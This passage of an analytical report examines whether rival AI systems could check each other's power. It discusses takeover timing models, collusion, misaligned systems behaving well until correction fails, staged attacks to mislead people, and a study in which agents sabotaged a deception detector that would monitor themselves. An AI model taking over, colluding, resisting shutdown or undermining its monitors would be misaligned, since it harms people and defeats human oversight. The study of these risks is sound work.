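# Whether Rival Ambitious AI Systems Can Keep Humans Safe by Checking Each Other

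## The proposal and the constitutional idea behind it

Some writers on AI safety propose that people could live safely among very powerful AI systems without fully trusting any of them. Several developers would build competing systems of comparable strength, and each system would have its own reasons to notice and resist another's attempt to seize power. The proposal is called "Madisonian" because it draws on constitutional government, particularly James Madison's defence of the American separation of powers.

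The proposal is a response to the difficulty of knowing whether a highly capable AI system can be trusted. An AI system is *aligned* if it reliably pursues what people want from it, and *misaligned* if it pursues something else. People can usually see what has gone wrong with a weak system and switch it off, but they have to judge a system much more capable than its overseers mostly by how it behaves. A misaligned system that expected to be corrected would have a reason to behave well until correction no longer worked. One response is to try harder to align the system, or at least to make it *corrigible*, meaning willing to let the people responsible for it correct it, overrule it or shut it down. Nobody may ever be sure that this effort has succeeded, so the question behind the Madisonian response is whether several systems, none of them fully trusted, could keep each other from harming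 people.

The question only makes sense in a *multipolar* outcome, where several AI systems shape the future and none can overpower all the others. In a *unipolar* outcome, one dominant system shapes the future, and any safety people have depends on that system alone. In this report, AI systems are rivals if they have comparable strength, were developed independently and compete with each other. Copies of one model don't count as rivals because they share any flaws it has.

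### Madison's design

The idea goes back to *Federalist 51*, the February 1788 essay in which Madison defended the proposed US Constitution against critics who feared that the legislature or the executive would usurp the other's authority. Madison thought that declaring each branch's limits in a constitution was inadequate, so he looked for an internal structure of government in which the branches would keep each other within those limits.

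Part of the answer is to make the branches independent of each other. The members of one branch should have as little say as possible in appointing those of another, and should not depend on another branch for their pay. Taken strictly, this would mean that the people choose every legislator, executive and judge through entirely separate channels. Madison allowed an exception for judges because the job needs special qualifications and because permanent tenure soon ends any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them.

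But independence only gives each branch a will of its own. For Madison, the greater security lies in giving the people who run each branch both the constitutional means to resist encroachment and personal motives to use them. The veto is an example of a means, since it lets a president block a bill. The motive comes from tying the officeholder's own interest to the rights of the office, so that a president who lets Congress take away the presidency's powers loses something personally. Officials need both, because without a motive they will let an encroachment pass, and without the means they can't stop it. This is the reasoning behind Madison's often-quoted line, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition."

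The same two requirements apply to AI. Here, a *check* means that one system has both the power and the willingness to detect, expose or block another's attempt to exceed its authority.

Madison's design uses rival interests to make up for "the defect of better motives", so it does not require good officeholders. This appeals to people who doubt that anyone can verify an AI's motives. But the design does require a particular kind of ambition. *Power-seeking* means trying to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom from correction, either as an end or as a means to other goals. Madison's design needs ambition that is *role-bound*, a drive to defend and exercise only the powers of one assigned office. *Open-ended* ambition has no limit of role, time or quantity, and the other branches are supposed to stop it.

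Madison also did not expect a balance to arise by itself. He thought the legislature was naturally the strongest branch in a republic, so he wanted to split it into two houses, elected in different ways and connected as little as possible. He thought the weaker executive needed strengthening, but he was wary of an absolute veto, which a president might lack the firmness to use on ordinary occasions and might abuse on extraordinary ones. Someone therefore has to judge how strong each party is, adjust their powers, and consider how any added powers could be misused.

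The essay also bears on the choice between one AI guardian and many AI rivals, although Madison was writing about majorities and minorities. A society can protect its weaker members by setting up a power independent of it, such as a hereditary ruler. Madison called that a precarious security, because such a power may side with the oppressors or turn on everyone. He preferred a society with so many different interests that an unjust majority would rarely form. A single AI system that protects people because it happens to be benevolent looks much like the hereditary ruler. It is far less clear that a handful of AI systems looks like Madison's crowd of interests, since he thought the degree of security depended on the number of interests.

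Madison called all these devices "auxiliary precautions", additions to the primary control on government, which is its dependence on the people.

He was also planning for human officials, who have roughly similar abilities, cannot run copies of themselves, and arrive in office with ambitions already in place. An AI developer cannot rely on any of these conditions. The competing systems get their motives from training, which may not produce the ones the developer intended, and their relative strength can change with the next model.

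### How the idea reached AI

Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made an early statement of the idea. He observed that ideas keep other ideas in check and that institutions do the same to other institutions, which suggested to him that "AI systems can control AI systems". *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future*, quotes the remark and dates it to 1988, though *Engines of Creation*, the book it cites, first came out in 1986. The remark is only an analogy, and it doesn't specify which AI systems would control the others or why they would do so.

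David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, has pushed the idea longest. His version began as a theory of human institutions. In *Disputation Arenas* (2000), he treated science, courts, democracy and markets as arenas that use human competitiveness instead of suppressing it, and hoped the internet could become a fifth. The arenas depend on rules. In the passage that the economist Arnold Kling highlights in *David Brin on Disputation Arenas*, Brin credits their success to years of fine-tuning, which reduced cheating and let quality or truth win much of the time.

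Brin applied this to AI in August 2009, in an essay that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies carries under the title *The Real Reason to Ensure AI Rights*. Brin argues, roughly, that every mind is deluded about something, including the minds of leaders. Logic and scientific habits of self-doubt help, perhaps enormously, but no method that a mind applies to itself removes all its errors. Criticism from others does work, if nobody, however powerful, can escape it. Brin calls this *reciprocal accountability* and counts the checks and balances of the US Constitution among its forms. New artificial minds will have delusions too, so he thinks the most reassuring sight for ordinary humans would be "a great diversity of mega minds" competing vigorously, under civil rules, and holding each other to account.

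Brin adds that people are already in this position. Most citizens can't follow the details of science or finance, but they watch experts and leaders argue and take comfort from that.

Brin's argument differs somewhat from Madison's, because Madison worried about officials who encroach on each other's powers, while Brin's essay is mostly about minds that make mistakes. Criticism is a good remedy for mistakes when whoever made them is willing or forced to listen. But a system that seizes power on purpose has made no mistake for a critic to point out, so someone has to stop it. Brin says that such arrangements help prevent one or a few machine minds from taking control, but the essay explains in far more detail how rivals find errors than how they would block a takeover.

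It drew an objection quickly. The blogger Michael Anissimov replied that Brin was treating AI systems too much like people. The essay had suggested that AIs who felt vested in a civilisation that considered them human might join in its give and take. Anissimov answered that the disposition to care about such an invitation evolved in humans over millions of years of group life, and that no AI will have it unless someone studies it closely and builds it in. A post on the Foresight Institute's site, *Mind Children*, quotes this reply, grants that it is true, and denies that it matters much. On that view nobody is relying on gratitude. Belonging to civilisation brings such large advantages that a rational AI would have no other choice. (The post also credits the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose book *Mind Children* appeared in 1988, with having seen things this way before Brin did.)

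The answer improves the proposal by replacing a hope about feelings with a claim about incentives, but that claim is still only an assertion. Whether an AI system does better inside civilisation than by taking it over depends on how strong the system is and what it wants, and a strong enough system could do better by taking over. The competition "under civil rules" that Brin describes also depends on a restraint that somebody has to instil or enforce, because the systems must compete vigorously without ever using force on each other. Even if they held each other to account perfectly, they might not look after people. Brin ends the essay with the thought that our "godlike grandchildren" may still care about us, but his argument about mutual criticism doesn't support it.

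### Brin's conditions, and the current version

In later writings, Brin is more specific about the conditions for his proposal. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?* he asks for many different kinds of artificial mind, built to different designs, which compete fairly and mostly in the open. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) thinks that nearly everyone in the field pictures future AI as the slave of a corporation, a blob that spreads everywhere, or a single all-controlling machine. None of these can have rivals of the kind the proposal needs. So his first condition is individuation, which means that the most powerful AI systems must be distinct individuals, each able to say "I am me", so that they can compete and be held responsible.

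Brin also wants AI systems to have incentives to expose their rivals' faults, such as additional computing resources. Another condition, which he calls tricky, is that systems that grow larger and smarter while acting benevolently would earn the right to reproduce by splitting into entities small enough to keep the competition fair. This addresses Madison's problem of a branch that becomes too powerful, though Madison divided the legislature in advance, while Brin would let a successful AI divide as a reward. Finally, there must be rules and referees, a phrase from a reader of Brin's blog who worried that competition among AIs would turn into an arms race. Brin agreed entirely.

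He doesn't claim that any of this is foolproof. He expects some AI to cheat, calls cheating a law of nature, and says that at some point "you must trust your children". That is awkward for the proposal, because its appeal was that people could be safe without trusting AI.

The current form of the proposal dates from January 2026, when Brin wrote *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities* in answer to a survey on resilience in the age of AI. He argues that the tools for living with AI already exist in the ways modern citizens deal with each other, such as competition among lawyers, businesses, philosophers and scientists. If the same method is applied to synthetic beings, they "might then hold each other accountable". He calls it the only method that ever tamed human predators. He contrasts it with state regulation, kill switches, coercive programming and attempts to teach machines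 ethical values. He thinks those attempts to teach values will run into the many counterexamples in the machines' training data.

At the end of the same month, Brin (2026) suggested on his blog that powerful AI might choose open competition for itself, as George Washington and some other leaders did, because the benefits are so large. He conceded that a flatter society may be less stable than a pyramid of power. This is a serious concession for a safety proposal, because a balance that makes everyone richer and then collapses into rule by one system has failed at its main purpose. By March he was also proposing practical measures. In Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), an interview about his book *AIlien Minds*, he called for a unique digital licence for every AI agent and for "white hat" AI systems to fight the predatory ones. The licences would let outsiders check whether AI agents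 are separate individuals.

### The constitutional argument in *Gaming the Future*

Brin relies mostly on examples. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Drexler helped to found, gives the fullest constitutional argument, which begins with the dangers of a single dominant AI system. If military powers believed that one system, or the people who control it, was likely to take over the world, they would have reason to strike first, even if the takeover was actually impossible. If the takeover succeeded peacefully, the outcome would depend on whether that system had the right goals, and philosophers have not settled what the right goals are for humans, let alone for anything else.

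The Foresight Institute proposes instead to extend the institutions that people already have. It describes civilisation as a kind of superintelligence that combines the efforts of many people and organisations, and that broadly serves human interests because it favours voluntary cooperation. New AI systems should join it as further participants. The model is the US Constitution, which gives each official the least power the job requires and sets institutions against each other, making government slower in order to avoid tyranny. The framers aimed to rule out the worst cases rather than build the best possible government, and the institute argues that designers of an AI order should do the same. It considers giving conflicting institutions limited means more realistic than building any single system with the right goals.

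The Foresight Institute therefore concludes that as long as AI systems pursue their goals in a voluntary, multipolar world, people "need not worry about their goal structure". On this view, an AI that wants more resources is no threat if it can get them only by offering others something they want.

The conclusion depends on dealings being voluntary, so it holds only where no system can take what it wants by force. The Foresight Institute says that if one entity grows until the rest of the world is not much bigger than it is, the shared expectation of voluntary dealing can break down. While every participant is small, each has an interest in maintaining the framework that lets it profit from the others. Madison made a related point that in a state of nature, uncertainty about their own position leads even the strong to submit to a government that protects the weak. A system that was confident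 of winning would not have that reason to submit.

History gives the argument some support, but all of it concerns humans. The US Constitution has lasted through an industrial revolution, and the Foresight Institute recommends also studying other balanced orders, such as Switzerland and three that no longer exist, the Dutch United Provinces, the Holy Roman Empire and the Peloponnesian League. The Foresight Institute itself raises the closest precedent for a large gap in intelligence, which is the relationship between humans and other animals. They have never had a framework for dealing with each other voluntarily, and people have treated animals atrociously.

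The Madisonian proposal is easy to confuse with a view the same chapter quotes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He expects many AIs to work together to stop the occasional bad actor, much as most humans are good and can contain the rest. His view requires most AIs to behave well, whereas the Madisonian proposal is supposed to work even if no single AI is trustworthy. That would be a much more valuable result, but it is also harder to achieve.

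Writing about AI also uses "Madisonian" to describe dividing power among AI, people, states and firms. *The Digital Gorilla: Rebalancing Power in the Age of AI* (2026) is part of that discussion. AI is one party to that balance, and human institutions are the others. In the proposal examined here, AI systems do most of the checking, on each other, and people are mainly the intended beneficiaries. Someone could accept the broader division of power and still think that rival AIs would do a poor job of protecting people.

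### Five steps the design depends on

For rivalry to protect people, five things have to be true together.

1. Comparable rivals exist. Independent developers build several systems of similar strength, and none of the systems pulls so far ahead that it can defeat the rest combined.

2. Each system has a motive to resist the others. Madison found ambition ready-made in politicians. In an AI system it has to come from training, from incentives or from goals that the system already has, and ambition strong enough to resist a rival may also be strong enough to threaten people.

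3. The systems expose each other instead of colluding. *Collusion* means cooperation between AI systems that were meant to check each other, at the expense of the people relying on the check. Two systems that both want freedom from human correction might gain more from a deal than from informing on each other.

4. People remain worth protecting. A system may fight off a rival purely for its own sake, and once the rival is beaten it needs some further reason to leave people their lives, property and say in affairs.

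5. Someone enforces the rules. Brin's referees and the Foresight Institute's ban on force both presuppose an *enforcing authority*, a body strong enough to make every competitor obey, including the one that is winning.

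## Why several AI systems might be safer than one

The five steps are worth testing only if several rival systems would leave people safer than one dominant system would. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that they would. Their draft paper is about what they call the polarity problem, which is how likely a unipolar outcome is once at least one strategic, power-seeking AI exists. They assume that such systems can improve themselves, will eventually become *superintelligences*, far more capable than any human, and will then shape the future more or less alone.

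### One gamble or many

Suppose that each new AI system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single system defeats all the others, humanity's future depends on a 10% chance that the winner shares its values. If a large population of superintelligences survives instead, then by the law of large numbers about a tenth of them will be aligned, and those systems will act as people's advocates. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity is more likely to survive in the second case.

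The expected share of power held by friendly systems is the same in both worlds, since a 10% chance of all the power averages out to 10% of it. The large population only removes the luck. That's a big improvement if people can survive with friendly systems holding a small share of power, say a twentieth, because a large population will almost certainly supply that much. But if survival requires a friendly majority, a large population almost certainly won't have one, and people would do better gambling on a single system. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that a "critical mass" of aligned systems might be enough, but the thought experiment doesn't show how large that is.

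With only a few systems, luck still matters a lot. If each system's alignment is an independent 10% draw, the chances are:

| Number of systems | At least one aligned | More than half aligned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.015% |

The row for three systems is probably closest to the present. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier developers in the United States and a changing group of dozens of strong ones in China. With three systems, people would still face a 73% chance of having no aligned advocate. If the systems share flaws, the draws aren't independent, and both columns move back towards 10%.

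As stated, this argument is about misaligned AI. It applies to human tyranny only if "aligned" excludes a system that faithfully serves a dictator.

### Weak parties in a close contest

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's second argument doesn't depend on having many aligned systems. Small states often gain influence by joining coalitions, and people might do the same among superintelligences that mostly don't care about them. A reader's comment on *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a Foresight Institute essay, adds that there may be a level of AI that people could never defeat or control by themselves, but that if two systems at that level fought each other, people could still change the outcome by choosing a side.

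If one bloc has 49 units of power, another has 48 and people have 3, then people decide who wins, and both blocs have a reason to offer them something. If the blocs have 60 and 37, people's 3 units can't change the outcome. So the argument works only if the contest is close and people control something that superintelligences can't easily replace or seize, perhaps electricity supplies or data centres. A bloc that fears people will join the other side could also disable them first, which might be easier than bargaining.

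This argument applies to would-be human tyrants as well as to misaligned AI, because citizens have some leverage over either if they can support a rival.

### What can go wrong at the centre

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* is mostly about the dangers of a unipolar world. In the extreme case, one global authority controls one superintelligence and uses it to manage every other risk, with stringent surveillance. The essay gives several reasons to doubt that this is safer than having many competing systems, though many people think it is.

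One reason several AI systems might be safer is that a single powerful one is a single point of failure. An accident in it affects everyone, and its concentrated power attracts attacks and extortion. The essay's engineering example is seL4, an operating-system kernel that gives each software component only the access it needs for its task, so an attacker who breaks into one component gets little else. Autonomous systems secured with seL4 withstood a challenge from DARPA, the US military research agency. The example illustrates containing damage well but fits rivalry less well, because the components stay separate only as long as they all obey the kernel.

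Corruption is another danger. If one organisation holds ultimate power, the people inside it will compete intensely for control, and ruthless people have an advantage. So the founders' good intentions may have little influence after a few changes of leadership. According to the essay, unipolar government has historically coincided with totalitarianism, severe human rights abuses and genocide.

These are worries about human tyranny, and solving alignment in the narrow technical sense wouldn't remove them. It might make them worse, since a tyrant wants an AI that reliably obeys its owner. The essay's point about deception concerns misaligned AI. A single organisation typically spends less on red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults) than a whole ecosystem of developers and users does, so a deceptive system would have a better chance of fooling it. The single point of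 failure is a danger with either a human tyrant or a misaligned AI, and so is value lock-in, where whoever or whatever is in charge makes its values permanent.

The essay also lists what can go wrong with many powerful actors. More actors could make engineered pathogens or launch devastating cyberattacks. Any of them might attempt a takeover at any time, and all of them could get stuck in *multipolar traps*, where each actor's self-interest leads to a result worse for everyone. The essay concludes that multipolar outcomes deserve far more study than they get and may turn out to be the lesser evil. That seems right, but several centres of power protect people from tyranny only if people can leave one for another or play one off against another. Three AI-equipped governments could each oppress their own population while maintaining a balance of power among themselves.

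### Whether rivals would coexist at all

All these benefits disappear if the first system to become powerful enough simply disables the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it would have a strong reason to try, because a rival might later get in its way. Later systems would expect the attack and prepare for it, so the result depends on timing. Their Lag-Attack-Defense model has four quantities, all of them lengths of time:

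- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment a system comes into existence until it is pursuing its own goals and can plan an attack or a defense.
- Lag time (LT) is how much later the second system begins its takeoff.
- Attack time (AT) is how long the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disables an undefended rival.
- Defense time (DT) is how long the second system needs to put up a defense that works.

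Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack comes at TT + AT and the defense is ready at LT + TT + DT. Takeoff time appears in both sums, so it cancels. One system dominates when

AT < LT + DT.

The condition favours the attacker. If attack and defense take equally long, any lag at all is enough for the leader to win.

Nobody knows these times, but rough beliefs about them give a lower bound on the chance of dominance. The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defense time is longer than the attack time, which is true in four of the six possible orderings of the three quantities. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider someone who expects the lag to last months and attacks and defenses to take days, with defense about twice as fast. That person might give the four orderings probabilities of 70%, 20%, 1% and 1%, so the chance of dominance is at least 92%. It could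 be higher because the leader can also win in the other two orderings. For example, if an attack takes ten days, the lag is seven days and the defense takes five, the attack takes longer than either but still arrives two days before the defense is ready.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each quantity as a normally distributed variable to calculate the exact probability that the leader will dominate. In their first example, lag, attack and defense have means of 60, 6 and 3 and standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1, and the leader is almost certain to dominate. In the second example, the means are 15, 30 and 3, the standard deviations are 3, 3 and 1, and the probability falls to about 0.3%.

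The second figure comes from the difference LT + DT − AT, which is positive exactly when the leader wins. Its mean is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12. The variances of independent variables add even when one is subtracted, so the variance is 3² + 1² + 3² = 19 and the standard deviation is about 4.36. To be positive, the difference has to be more than 12 / 4.36 ≈ 2.75 standard deviations above its mean, which happens about 0.3% of the time for a normal variable. In the first example, the mean is +57 and the standard deviation is about 3.3, so zero is 17 standard deviations below the mean.

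These numbers look more precise than they are. If the unit is days, a standard deviation of 3 means we know to within about a week how long one superintelligence would need to disable another. Setting the standard deviation of all three quantities to 10, without changing their means, increases the chance of dominance in the second example from 0.3% to 24%.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use cybersecurity as a guide to whether attack or defense is faster. If a system has 100 equally hard-to-find flaws, and attacker and defender each find one, the defender has only a 1% chance of having fixed the flaw the attacker uses. A defender who finds 95 is in a much better position. So attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, and the advantage may pass to defenders as investment grows. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022)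 is more optimistic, arguing that building enough power to block a takeover usually takes less time than building enough to dominate. Wu points out that the United States had nuclear weapons first and still didn't gain control of the world. That's a fair point about human states, but the United States also never tried to disable every potential rival, as the leader would in the model.

### How far apart the developers are

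The lag is the only term in the model with a rough present-day counterpart, the gap between leading developers. That gap is small among the top American companies. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many tests, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. By late October another Anthropic model had matched Astra, and Google was closer to the lead than at any time since February, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The lead also changes often. According to figures in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top position has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

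Epoch AI, the research group that runs the index, found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) trailed closed ones by eight points on average, or four months. At that rate, the two-point gap between the leading companies is about a month. Using a 30-day lag in the second example, with everything else unchanged, raises the chance of dominance from 0.3% to about 75%. So even this small gap would be dangerous if an attack took a month, and the rivals would probably coexist only if attacks took noticeably longer.

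Chinese developers are further behind, though the size of the gap depends on the measure. In Epoch AI's data, they have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on December 3. The Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先*, cites a different index on which the three American leaders score 65, 62 and 62 and Kimi scores 47. The same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on that index until a revision in October added harder software, research and reasoning tasks. Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cyberattack and cyberdefense, the areas closest to what the theoretical model is about.

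If the first superintelligence were American, the only rivals near enough to resist it would probably be other American companies' systems. Those rivals might still help against a misaligned AI, but they would be a much weaker protection against human tyranny, because one government could try to take control of all the systems.

Benchmark gaps are also an imperfect measure of the lag in the model, which is the time between takeoffs. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A small gap can also become a large one if AI starts speeding up its own development. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which AI takes nine months to go from human level to a crossover point, then three more to reach strong superintelligence. A developer with a six-month lead then reaches strong superintelligence three months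 before its closest rival reaches the crossover. This makes no difference in the simple model, where the winner depends only on when attacks and defenses are ready. If relative strength also matters, which seems likely, the simple model understates the danger of an accelerating leader.

### When a system would rather not attack

So far the leader attacks automatically. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein go on to let it choose, by comparing what it expects from attacking with what it expects from leaving its rivals alone. If *p* is its chance of winning, it attacks when

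*p* > (value of peace − value of failure) / (value of victory − value of failure).

Suppose a system values victory at 100, peace at 50 and a failed attack at 40. It will attack if its chance of winning is above 17%. If severe retaliation lowers the value of a failed attack to −100, that threshold rises to 75%. If failure stays at 40 but the system has limited goals and values victory at only 60, the threshold is 50%. These illustrative numbers show why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend making failed attacks worse for the attacker and building systems that gain little from total victory. Without a substantial penalty for failure, they expect potential attackers to attack almost always.

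Having more rivals should help too. A system with a 90% chance of beating any one of five rivals has only a 59% chance of beating all five, if the contests are independent. It also has to divide its resources among them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that a system should be more cautious if it doesn't know whether it is the leader, because it might be behind. In that case, an attack would probably fail and use up resources the system needed for defense.

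This conflicts with *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which counts uncertainty about the balance of power among the causes of war. AI capabilities are hard to count or measure, so two states might both believe they have a good chance of winning. Both views can be right, because systems can react to ignorance in different ways. A system that knows it can't tell who is ahead has a reason to hold back, but one that overrates its own secret strengths doesn't. Keeping rivals ignorant of each other's capabilities is therefore a risky way to keep them peaceful.

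### Rivals that can't afford to wait

A misaligned AI with rivals might be unable to spend years behaving well while it quietly gathers strength. If one system wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another wants to fill it with pencils, each is a mortal threat to the other, and every new system threatens both. Even an updated version of the same software may have slightly different goals, so a system has only until its replacement to act. Misaligned systems would then have to strike before they were ready, and their failed attempts would expose them.

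A simple model shows when this works. A system's chance of final success is its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of equally strong systems competing at that point. Suppose its chance of defeating humanity starts at 1% and doubles every year, while the number of systems starts at one and grows by half every year. Waiting improves the system's odds because its strength grows faster than the competition. It waits between six and seven years, until it is sure of defeating humanity, and then has about a 7% chance of beating the others. If the two growth rates are swapped, the chance of success is highest on the first day, so a rational system that improves this slowly attacks at once, even though its odds are only 1%.

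If systems of the slow kind came first, people would see a series of failed attacks and could prepare for better ones. Systems might also report each other to people to remove a competitor, or join forces against whichever of them was closest to winning. This advantage of having many rivals applies only to misaligned AI. A human tyrant who controls an obedient system has no such deadline unless other tyrants are competing.

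But the argument depends on several conditions that may not hold. Systems that improve quickly can still wait before acting. The pressure to hurry also favours fast plans over reliable ones, and a plan with a 50% chance of success is dangerous even if its failure would serve as a warning. A system that wants fewer competitors could also create a misleading warning by arranging for a rival to stage a moderately destructive attack, frightening people into building less AI while leaving itself in place.

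The paperclip and pencil systems might also avoid fighting by agreeing to pursue both goals in proportion to their strength, an arrangement sometimes called a values handshake. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that such deals would hold. They draw on the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that rational parties sometimes fight, even though war harms both, because each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or because neither can trust the other to keep its word. A leader that extracts concessions from a laggard can still attack it later, so the laggard has little reason to concede anything. AI systems may be able to handle these problems better than states if they can inspect each other's code and verify what the other will do. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* treats that as a hopeful route to cooperation, but it could also help rival systems collude instead of exposing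 each other.

### War, first strikes and racing

Peace among the systems matters because people would be living in the middle of any war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humanity might end up as a "civilian casualty" of long, pointless fighting between AI systems, even if many of the systems were aligned. The danger exists even without misalignment, because obedient systems could fight on behalf of hostile governments.

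War is a recurring risk, whereas the single gamble is taken once. If every year of rivalry carried a 1% chance of a war that people didn't survive, their chance of surviving would fall to 10% after about 230 years, the same as in the single gamble. At 3% a year, it would take about 75 years. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that the single gamble could be safer, depending on how likely persistent conflict is. They still prefer several systems on balance, but that preference depends on the probability of war, which they don't estimate.

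The fighting could also start before any superintelligence exists. States have gone to war in the past because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues see good reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power, since both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The same fear could make a dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, more dangerous.

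The Foresight Institute reasonably argues that the danger of such first strikes counts against unipolar projects. The temptation to strike first is strongest when several powers exist and one seems about to become dominant. A stable balance of power reduces this temptation, but it returns whenever the balance becomes unstable. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar problem between people and AI. If people feared that an AI was about to gain the upper hand, and the AI expected them to shut it down, both could have an incentive to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate.

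Racing could also lower each system's chance of being aligned, which is 10% in the thought experiment. If developers or governments believe that the first to reach superintelligence wins everything, safety work looks like lost time, and Rendall and colleagues expect a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation. If there are three systems and one aligned system is enough, racing would have to reduce each system's chance of alignment to about 3.5% before people did worse than with a single system at 10%. If people need two of the three to be aligned, they are worse off than with a single system even without racing.

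Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein aren't sure that encouraging more developers would make people safer overall. More projects mean shorter lags, which makes coexistence more likely. But more projects also make humanity less likely to decide against building any power-seeking AI, and they make dangerous systems harder to detect and disable. Greater variety among the systems has a similar drawback, since a method that aligns one may not work on another.

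Short lags can also arise without racing. If the leading developer pauses for a month to do safety work, its lead shrinks by a month and the odds of coexistence improve, but if a developer that is behind pauses for a month, the gap grows by that much. A developer that isn't sure of its position therefore can't tell whether pausing would make the balance safer, unless its rivals agree to pause too.

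## Whether a check on power needs AI systems that want power

Suppose that several comparable AI systems do coexist. They still won't check each other unless something makes each of them act when another exceeds its authority. Madison could rely on the ambition of politicians. An AI developer would have to create a substitute for it, and the central objection to the Madisonian proposal is that this substitute may be as dangerous as the thing it guards against:

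1. A system that checks others needs a motive to resist their encroachments.
2. In Madison's design, that motive is ambition.
3. A system without ambition may stand down when someone tells it to.
4. A system with ambition may also resist correction by people.
5. So a developer who builds effective checks of this kind also builds the disposition that the checks exist to contain.

This argument is about likelihood, since a system might stand down or resist people but is not certain to do either. It also depends on AI systems needing the same motive as humans to check power. If another motive would work, developers could build systems that check power without making them ambitious.

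In a footnote to his 2023 proposal, Brin recalls the myths of Prometheus and Pandora and writes that people must decide whether it is wise to give their creations a sense of self and ambition, or whether to keep them tightly controlled, as Zeus tried to do. His own plan takes the first course, with separate AI individuals competing for rewards.

### A motive without ambition

Some motive seems necessary, because current language models don't compete much by default. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) compared ordinary debates between models with debates in which the prompt made them compete. The competing models praised themselves more, used more inflammatory language and became more aggressive. Models in the ordinary debates showed little of this behavior except some mild self-praise.

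*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested AI agents in two standard games, one about sharing a network and one in which competing firms decide how much to produce. In the second game, cooperating means acting as a cartel at customers' expense. When the prompts covered several rounds and described a situation in which everyone could gain, the agents tended to cooperate, even though each could have done better by not cooperating.

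But in the debates, a prompt was enough to give the models a motive, and they didn't need a lasting desire for power. This supports the simplest reply to the objection, that an AI system may need only a task to expose a rival, just as an auditor can uncover a fraud without wanting to run the company.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose something close to an auditor with no ambition. Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate probabilities, but would not pursue goals in the world. One use would be as a guardrail for AI agents, a role that requires no stake in the result. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate how likely the action is to cause various harms and block it if the risk is higher than people have decided to tolerate.

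But a task is enough only if the auditor can see what it is auditing. An experiment in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this access matters. Two AI agents bid for a contract, a third acted as the client and chose between them, and a fourth, the auditor, looked for lies. GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor. The auditor could compare the bids with private descriptions of what each bidder could really do, and its findings agreed closely with those of human annotators. The client saw only what the bidders told it. A real auditor of a rival company's AI would be closer to the client's position unless somebody forced the company to open its records.

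The auditor also needs to have nothing to lose from an honest finding. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) gave AI agents with working tools decisions about themselves, such as whether to accept a shutdown or report their own mistakes. In one pair of scenarios, an agent labelled transcripts that would be used to train a deception detector. It mislabelled deceptive transcripts in 21% of cases when the detector would monitor the agent itself, and in 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. The difference is a good reason to use independently developed auditors, but it also suggests that an auditor may cheat if the same rules will later apply to it.

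Finally, an auditor only reports. If an AI system has begun to seize data centres, somebody has to stop it. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail can block an agent's actions, but only because the agent's operators have routed them through it, so it would not block those of a rival company's system or one that has escaped. The reply therefore works for detecting and exposing misconduct, provided that people or a body they control can act on what the auditor finds. But it gives up the part of Madison's design in which the competing parties have the strength and the will to fight back.

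### Teaching AI systems to catch each other's lies

Even an unambitious auditor may be dangerous because of what it has to know about minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist best known for arguing that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, made this argument in a reply to Drexler. Drexler had suggested using AI systems that excel at limited tasks, including engineering design, strategic planning and attacks on test defences, to build strong protections before more dangerous AI arrives. Yudkowsky said it would be safer to build an AI that thinks only about one engineering problem, such as nanotechnology, and knows as little as possible about minds.

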